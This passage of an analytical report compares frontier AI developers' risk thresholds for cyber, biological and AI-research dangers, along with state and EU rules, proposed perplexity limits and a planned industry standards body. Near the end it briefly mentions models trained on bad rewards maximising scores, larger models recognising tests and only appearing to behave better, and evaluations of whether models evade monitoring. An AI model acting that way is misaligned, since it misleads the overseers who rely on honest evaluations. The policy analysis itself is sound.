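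The authors considered a cut point such as 5% but rejected it because someone would have to justify the number, whereas the difference between no successes and one is harder to dispute. Acting on a single success is also a good precaution, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. But a regulator who takes this view should drop the statistical condition and agree on the number of runs.

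Once most new models can finish the simulation, the floor will no longer distinguish between them. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose higher levels for finding unknown flaws without human help and for complete attacks on well-defended targets. They suggest a test for finding and exploiting flaws, but no comparable test for complete attacks. They also conclude that nobody can yet harmonise OpenAI's Critical tier, which would need a counterpart among these higher levels.

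The cyber floor is the more useful half of their work on cyberattacks, even though it doesn't convert anything into dollars. They say it would stand even if someone revised all their harm estimates. Like the common cut points for chemicals, it relies on a shared test. The dollar estimates still help show why the same capability may call for different safeguards under different release conditions, and which facts about screening and monitoring an auditor would need to check.

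### Why there is no biological floor

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but measure harm in casualties. They couldn't fill it in. Cybersecurity analysts can check their estimates against records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that almost no such records exist. Nobody has observed how often people would attempt one with an AI model's help, how often they would succeed, or how many people they would harm. Experts can guess, and a careful process can improve their guesses, but there is no record to check them against.

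There is also no test that could serve the same purpose as the 32-step simulation. It would have to be hard enough to distinguish the best models, accepted across the industry, and broad enough to cover an attack from planning to execution. Some existing tests are now too easy, and others cover only some of these stages. Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model, come closest to covering them all, but outsiders can't repeat them.

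The results of those trials are also hard to interpret. In two of them, participants with the model scored 1.82 and then 1.97 times as high as those without it, just short of the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged a later model slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no published margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance.

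The paper describes what a floor would look like but doesn't set one. Experts would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success, and a computer would combine their estimates. Safeguards would apply if, for example, at least one in ten simulations showed the chance doubling. The model would have to help with the parts of an attack that are hardest today, because help with the easy parts would barely change the overall chance.

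The paper treats the lower biological tiers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as roughly equivalent, but acknowledges that they match only in wording. Even the wording differs on whether help with using the weapon is required. Without a shared test or an estimate of harm, we can't tell how often the definitions would give different results in practice.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research has many possible paths to harm, because a model that speeds up research could make every other danger arrive sooner, including ones nobody has thought of. Anterola and colleagues therefore compare the three developers' thresholds by the speed of AI progress.

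The quoted version of Anthropic's threshold, from April 2026, requires "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", which Anthropic explains as two years of normal progress in one year. OpenAI's Critical tier requires a new generation of models to take one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" and doesn't give a number.

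The authors argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can be equivalent. If progress runs at *k* times its normal rate for *t* years, the progress beyond the normal trend, measured in years of normal progress, is

*(k − 1) × t*

For Anthropic, this is (2 − 1) × 1, or one year. For OpenAI, it is (5 − 1) × ¼, also one year, if "several months" means three. The result is the same if capability grows exponentially, as long as progress is measured by how many times larger capability becomes.

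The result depends on how long "several months" is and on whether the two companies mean the same normal rate of progress. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two extra years of progress instead of one. OpenAI uses the 2024 rate, while Anthropic earlier used the average for 2018 to 2024. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as that average, OpenAI's threshold requires 1.5 times as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

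One proposal is a common minimum threshold of AI progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would measure that progress. The normal rate would come from a fixed past period. Otherwise, steadily accelerating progress would keep raising the "normal" rate, and models might never cross the threshold.

Their example is Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when Anthropic released it 134 days earlier, so the gain was 16 points, or 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, they use the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also 16 points but took 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below 5.

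This conclusion holds even though the authors read the scores from a chart. If each of the four scores were off by one point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be about 3.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to meet the floor. The authors also compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only 61 days earlier, and got a ratio of 3.29.

But two thresholds that require the same amount of extra progress can still be crossed by different models. The table shows four possible years. It covers only the rate of progress and assumes that someone measures the floor over the fastest three months.

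| Pace of progress | Extra progress by the end of the year | Anthropic's doubling | Fivefold floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the normal rate all year | 1 year | Met | Not met |
| Five times for three months, then normal | 1 year | Met on average | Met |
| 2.66 times all year | 1.66 years | Met | Not met |
| 4.9 times all year | 3.9 years | Met | Not met |

A developer that kept up Mythos Preview's pace for a year would far exceed Anthropic's threshold without reaching the fivefold floor. Even at 4.9 times the normal rate, a developer would never reach it. However, five times the normal rate for three months is enough to double the average for the year, provided that progress doesn't then fall below normal. Meeting the floor is therefore good evidence that a developer has also reached Anthropic's rate, but missing it is only weak evidence that the developer hasn't.

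Anterola and colleagues chose the less demanding standard so that every company could accept it and Anthropic could keep its stricter one. This makes sense for a minimum, but it lets the most permissive company set that minimum for everyone. If that company loosened its threshold, the same reasoning would lower the minimum too.

Gaps between model releases can also hide a burst of progress. If a developer released one model in January and the next a year later, and progress ran at five times the normal rate for the first three months and at the normal rate afterwards, the index would show an average of only twice the normal rate. The floor would not apply, even though the developer had met OpenAI's condition as the authors interpret it. They note that a company could delay a release to stay below the floor, and suggest that outside auditors might need to test models before release.

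The developers' thresholds also require AI to be responsible for the faster progress. For Anthropic, it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation. Anthropic relied partly on this condition when placing Mythos Preview below the threshold. The paper's test measures only speed, so a company could meet the floor by buying many more chips. The paper argues that faster progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause, because the other dangers from AI would also grow faster. That is reasonable, but it means the floor differs from the thresholds it is supposed to represent.

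### Rival ways to estimate the risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method for setting cyber thresholds. It uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each possible combination. The network includes many factors that affect each other, such as the strength of defences, rather than following one attack from start to finish. It gives the probability that the threat crosses a limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

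*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this with Murray's method, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of its authors, including Murray, work on one of the two methods, so the comparison isn't independent, but they openly discuss the weaknesses of both. A Bayesian network can quickly become too large to fill in. An outcome with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 8 combinations, but one with ten needs them for 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it struggles to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

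Other researchers use different units. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who measure how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in a cyberattack. Cost is easier to relate to what a model does, but it mixes time, money and knowledge. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, then combine them in a ten-level matrix. This avoids overstating precision, but very different risks can again share a tier.

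If two developers used different methods, their totals might not be comparable even if both were in dollars. The workshop paper suggests checking whether the methods produce the same ranking instead. Two methods might give different totals for the damage but both rank screening customers above adding a filter in the harm it would prevent. That ranking is enough for a company choosing where to spend money, but it can't show whether either company's model is above a limit of $1 billion, because that depends on the total.

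### The case against a single unit of harm

A dollar figure can look much more certain than it is. Workshop participants doubted that more detailed calculations were worth the effort when the data were so poor, and warned of a "false sense of accuracy". The steps of an attack aren't independent, since a model that is good at one is probably good at others. Accounting for this is laborious because the number of possible pairwise relationships rises from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten. If a test misses some of a model's abilities, every estimate based on it will be too low.

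Vague words are as uncertain as numerical estimates, but they make the uncertainty harder to notice. Murray and colleagues point out that if someone predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, others can see that the prediction was wrong. A prediction of "significant" uplift can't be checked this way. In one of their own calculations, they predict that once models master a particular cybersecurity test, each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks of a certain kind, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

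This answer works best for common crimes. Even there, models and attacks are changing simultaneously, so it is hard to tell what caused an increase. For catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper that nobody can validate the estimates against outcomes. Companies should publish ranges and assumptions along with any total. If a company's range runs from $100 million to $10 billion, a regulator with a $1 billion limit should treat the model's compliance as undecided.

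A unit of harm also leaves out benefits. One model might add $2 billion of harm and prevent $10 billion, while another adds $0.5 billion and prevents none. A limit of $1 billion on added harm would catch only the first, although the world would be better off with it. Anterola and colleagues reply that their floor is a reason for closer scrutiny, and that decisions about release should take other considerations into account. This is a good reply as long as crossing the floor leads only to safeguards and further review. If regulators used the floor to ban models, they would have to consider the benefits as well.

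The most difficult objection is that setting a threshold involves value judgements. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticised the first version of Anthropic's policy for defining a catastrophe by numbers of deaths and dollars without rigorously justifying them. The choice between a threshold of 10,000 deaths and one of 100,000 depends partly on who has the authority to decide what a life is worth. A company could also argue for a higher number to keep its model in a lower tier.

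Converting deaths into dollars requires putting a price on a life. At $5 million per life, 200 deaths are equivalent to $1 billion of damage, while at $10 million, only 100 are. Anterola and colleagues avoid choosing a figure by measuring cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, so they don't have a single unit for both. A company couldn't use their method to show that its "High" tiers for cybersecurity and biology represent the same amount of risk unless it also chose a dollar value for a life.

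A company that requires the same safeguards for two risk tiers is already treating them as similarly serious, even if it assigns them no numbers. An explicit conversion at least lets outsiders see and challenge the exchange rate, but it doesn't establish what the rate should be or give a company the right to choose it for everyone else.

Even when all harm is measured in dollars, a million frauds of $1,000 each add up to the same total as one attack that does $1 billion of damage. Safety frameworks exist mainly to prevent attacks on that scale, but most of the $67.9 billion estimate comes from small frauds. A developer could make the comparison more informative by reporting deaths and financial losses separately, and by giving the chance of a single very large event as well as the yearly total. The ranking of two developers' models might then depend on the measure used, and a regulator would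 have to decide which measure matters most.

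## What laws and standards bodies have made common so far

California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets the same harm threshold for every large AI developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But each developer still decides how capable a model must be before it poses such a risk. Other laws and standards also define some parts of a risk tier but let companies set the capability thresholds.

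### What the laws fix

California's SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic only if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act uses the same basic definition, so a company can apply it in both states.

The California definition also sets part of the baseline. It excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion therefore covers a recipe in a library book, but not one available only from another developer's model. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the recipe's availability from that other model could have lowered the rating of the model being assessed.

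The word "material" is much less clear. Suppose two companies each estimate a 0.1% chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 100 people. One could call that risk material and the other could disagree, and SB 53 doesn't specify how probable such a harm must be to count as material.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but their content still differs between companies. Suppose company A has promised to stop developing any model in its top tier, while company B has promised only to monitor one. If both keep developing equally dangerous models, only A breaks the law. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less. The main check on this is publicity, since a company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new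 version and justify the change.

Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, which reduce the public's reliance on a company's own account of whether it kept its promises. An auditor who holds each company to its own framework could pass two companies even if one runs ten times the risk of the other. But an auditor who worked for several companies would see how each applies its thresholds, and could be well placed to compare them.

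The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about how tiers are structured. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory normally defines its own tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and must refer to model capabilities, though the company can add other measures. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

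These conditions rule out some bad schemes, such as one whose top tier already contains every model the company makes, but they don't make two schemes comparable. Suppose company A's tiers start at scores of 20, 40 and 60 on a hacking test, and company B's start at 50 and 90. Both schemes meet all three conditions, but a model that scores 55 is in A's second tier and B's first.

| Part of a tier | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
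|---|---|---|
| Hazard covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control | Four named risks, plus any others the signatory identifies |
| Quantity judged | Deaths, injuries and property damage in the definition; developers choose what their thresholds measure | Capabilities, with other measures optional |
| Cut point | Fixed for the amount of harm, open for capability | Signatory's choice |
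| Baseline | Partly fixed | Signatory's choice |
| Measuring procedure | Developer describes its own | Tiers must be measurable; signatory chooses the tests |
| Uncertain cases | Developer's choice | Signatory must allow a safety margin and sets its size |
| Response | Developer must follow its own framework | Signatory must keep risks acceptable and explain what it accepts |

OpenAI has had to relate its own tiers to these legal categories. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific duties under the California law and the EU Code. OpenAI says the newer framework covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the Code's four named risks. The Preparedness Framework is narrower, with no tiers for manipulation or for nuclear and radiological weapons. The law has therefore influenced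 which hazards OpenAI addresses in public.

The harm thresholds don't match either. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California law but too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model could in principle stay below all of OpenAI's tiers and still pose a catastrophic risk under the law, which is a good reason for the company to keep a separate document for legal purposes.

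This pattern extends beyond California and the EU. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025. It found few official governance frameworks for general-purpose AI, and those focused largely on transparency and risk assessment. Readers can now learn more about each company's tiers than they could at the time of the Seoul commitments, but they still can't convert one company's tier into another's.

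### Why rivals' tiers affect behaviour

A developer may loosen its safeguards because of what it believes about a competitor. OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic's willingness to hold back a model depends partly on whether it has a significant lead over competitors. Google DeepMind's framework presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

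Stolen or downloadable models illustrate Google DeepMind's point. If four companies guard their weights well and a fifth gives away an equally dangerous model, an attacker will use the fifth company's model. The other four will have paid for security that doesn't prevent that attack. This is a serious argument for common rules, but each company can also use it as an excuse to wait for the others.

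Mistaken comparisons can lead companies with equally good safeguards to weaken them. Suppose companies A and B both have filters that stop 98% of dangerous requests, but B reports 90% because it uses a harsher test. A concludes that B is careless and relaxes its own filter to 95%. B then measures A's new filter with B's test, finds that it performs worse than before, and relaxes its own. OpenAI's promises to confirm that the risks have changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly would slow this process, but a shared test would prevent the mistaken comparison that starts it.

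Judging a lead over competitors is also difficult. Anthropic would have to compare its models with rivals' unreleased ones, and the result would depend on which versions it compared, as it did when testers disagreed about Mythos Preview. A company that believes its lead is six months when it is really one may wait longer than its policy requires, while a company that underestimates its lead may rush unnecessarily.

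OpenAI has complained publicly about this lack of information. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety work, which it describes as "a real competitive cost". OpenAI wrote in its November 30 proposal that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The complaint is credible, though OpenAI would obviously benefit from rules that slow its rivals whenever it slows down.

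### What general standards can contribute

International standards bodies have long worked to get organisations to describe risk in the same way. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international standards. They found it unclear whether the frameworks' tiers are comparable with one another, or whether they correspond to equal combinations of severity and probability. They recommend that future standards for advanced AI tie thresholds explicitly to severity and probability, and require enough consistency for people to compare tiers as levels of risk.

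Existing standards already address some of the problems in comparing risks. Under ISO/IEC 23894, which applies general risk management to AI, organisations should consider how to keep measurements consistent and account for combinations of risks. A board needs both before it can combine reports from different units. ISO 14971, for medical devices, requires a manufacturer that reuses an earlier risk analysis to examine how the differences between the two devices could create hazards. A similar rule for AI would apply when Anthropic draws conclusions about a newer model from an older one, as it did with Claude Opus 4.8.

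But a company could follow a recognised standard without making its tiers comparable with anyone else's. Standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and ISO 14971 as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company whose main objective is revenue could count a failed product launch as a risk under the first definition but not the second. Because general standards have to serve organisations as different as banks and shipyards, they also leave users to choose their own cut points between tiers.

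Standards also change slowly. Ziosi and colleagues report that ISO reviews its standards every five years, and that the International Electrotechnical Commission can take from 3 to 12 years between reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, went through nine versions of its policy in less than three years. A standard reviewed that rarely might require companies to keep using a particular AI test long after every new model got full marks on it.

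### The planned standards body

The largest developers have proposed to write standards themselves, and to do it faster. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American body that would test the most powerful systems before release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

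Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They then moved ahead without it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they aimed to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early 2027. By early December there was no sign of a launch or any published standard, and OpenAI's November 30 proposal for common standards doesn't mention the body.

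Its planned tasks could affect several parts of a tier. A Chinese account of the plan, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, criteria for whether companies have kept their voluntary commitments, and accreditation of auditors. The body would also set benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation. These benchmarks would create a shared cut point, but only between models that need evaluation and those that don't.

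Accredited auditors could be especially useful if they applied the same procedures at each company. The organisers have not decided whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models. If the body only checked whether each company kept its own promises, it would have the same limitation as an audit against a company's own framework.

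The comparison with FINRA is also incomplete, because FINRA writes rules for brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the three companies' planned body would have no such supervisor. The first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, including some of the rivals whose behaviour matters most to the three companies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes Meta as preferring that each developer take responsibility for its own products.

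### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated November 22, 2026, makes a more specific proposal about what to measure. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal and suggested that the first threshold depend on whether developers can monitor their models.

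Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the tester records the probability it gave to the one that actually came. For a text of *N* tokens with recorded probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, the log-perplexity is

*−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N*

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The log-perplexity is about 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.15 (lower is better), which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between 2.15 equally likely options.

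On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce important new results in mathematics. If the scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't claim to know what they will be.

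A general measure might reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, which a biology test can't do. Ordinary tests also stop distinguishing between models once they reach full marks, while researchers have used perplexity since GPT-2. But a safety framework has to specify what a company should prepare for, and the company can't tell from a score of 0.70 whether to expect a model that is better at hacking or at chemistry.

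The score also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total loss, 200, on a passage of 1,000 characters. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. A limit of 0.9 would stop the first company but not the second, even though the models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 for both, so this problem is simple to fix if the companies use the same passage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that a change of token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected even OpenAI's own curve.

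The choice of text is harder to agree on. OpenAI published results on its internal code, which other companies can't use, and acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A model trained mainly on legal documents would do worse on code than an equally capable model trained on software. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

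A perplexity limit would also give companies an incentive to make their models score worse. On most tests, developers want their models to look good, so testers worry that a model has seen the answers. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, although the model could be highly capable in every other respect. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, and would need access to the training data and methods, which companies guard closely.

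Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and then improve the model's reasoning and tool use with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful work. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and pointed out that perplexity doesn't depend on this second stage. Kaplan also compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures.

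| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capabilities index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Pachocki had already acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves capability without lowering perplexity. The comparison relies on an index that Anthropic itself calculates, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large, and both companies accept the explanation.

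The mismatch also appears for a specific danger, cyberattacks. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexities, according to Mowshowitz. But GPT-5.5 could finish AISI's simulated cyberattack, which no model had done until more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. A regulator who knew only the perplexities would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe, because companies might rely more on reinforcement learning. A model trained with badly designed rewards can learn to maximise a score instead of doing what people want. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small recent model, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This fits the idea that larger pretrained models behave better. But Kaplan cautions that larger models are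 also better at recognising a test, so they may only appear to behave better.

Even when models are tested on one agreed text, equal steps in perplexity may not be equal steps in ability. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to both perplexity and the Epoch index. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 closes half the remaining gap if that floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Therefore, although perplexity scores are very precise, they can at best rank models by intelligence, not measure how far apart they are.

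The link between scale and particular skills is also weak. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* studies five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and partly explains why such scores are hard to predict from scale. A model's ability to build a weapon will be even harder to predict.

For now, companies can't use the published values to compare themselves with each other. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves are comparable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the same problem, and that Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date.

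A limit could still be useful as an alarm. A company that reached it would have to pause and test for particular dangers, while separate thresholds would catch models that became dangerous through reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Kaplan both accept that no single number is enough. OpenAI's proposal pairs perplexity with other evaluations. Kaplan would instead combine an index of finished models' capabilities with tests of whether they can evade monitoring, a measure of how far AI is speeding up research, and auditors based inside the companies.

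Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit, if a reasonable third party applies it. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone later lifted or broke the limit, capabilities could jump in a few weeks instead of rising over a year. They still think the extra time is worth having, and would also limit research on training methods.

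### The case for common tiers now

Common tiers would make audits far more informative. Outsiders often can't even check whether a company has slowed down. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. If several companies had to meet the same published condition before resuming training, an auditor could compare their evidence directly.

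They would also reduce the pressure to weaken safeguards. The evidence for this pressure is mostly in the companies' own policies, which include exceptions for rivals' behaviour, presumably because the companies expect to need them. It is much harder to show that a company has lowered a safeguard because a rival did, since the company could cite other reasons for the change.

Fairness to cautious companies is a related argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that holding back Mythos Preview probably lost the company a large part of its lead. OpenAI has made a similar claim about its September pause. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and caution can also help a company's reputation. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show how investors judged the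 delay.

Amodei wants Congress to require leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun with a 14-day wait. A legal minimum would apply to every leading developer and leave stricter companies free to wait longer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary, presents Amodei's wider principles for legislation as the same kind of minimum. The rule would still need a shared definition of which models are new and capable enough to require the wait. Otherwise, a company could avoid it by labelling its own model as not new or capable enough.

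Banking provides some evidence that common rules work. European banks' risk estimates vary less where regulators constrain them more tightly, and the output floor limits what a bank can gain from an optimistic model. But bank supervisors have a record of defaults, while AI regulators would have to set some minimums without a comparable record, most obviously for biological weapons.

### The case for variety or delay

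Letting companies experiment has had real benefits, which supports the case for waiting to standardise. Ziosi and colleagues found practices in the developers' frameworks that general standards rarely include, such as quick checks that trigger a fuller evaluation and outside experts who try to defeat the safeguards. If governments had required every company to copy the existing standards in 2023, some of these practices might have appeared later or not at all. But Ziosi and colleagues' comparison can't show how much variety is enough. The twelve companies can learn from each other's approaches only if they publish enough detail to show which ones worked.

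The science of measurement is also immature, and a law can lock in a bad measure for years. The computing thresholds in current laws are an example. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. If SB 53 counts operations the same way Kaplan did, many of the year's most capable models fell below the threshold meant to identify them.

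The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore meet the EU's presumption but not California's definition. The two governments chose the same easily measured quantity but set different thresholds, much as India and the EU once did for toxic chemicals. California expected its definitions to become outdated and requires a state department to review them every year, which helps, although legislators still have to act on the review.

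Common rules can also favour the companies that write them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding what they are. Some in the industry have similar worries about the planned standards body, particularly its effect on developers of open models. A rule requiring companies to screen every customer would cost a large cloud provider money, but it would make releasing downloadable weights impossible.

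So far this is a reasonable suspicion about incentives, with little evidence of harm, because the body hasn't published any rules. Governments can also reduce the burden on smaller companies, as SB 53 does by requiring full frameworks only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a revenue-based exemption can also cover a small company that releases a dangerous model. An exemption based on capability would avoid that problem, but someone would first have to choose the test and the passing score, and the large developers currently have most of the people and computers needed to run the test.
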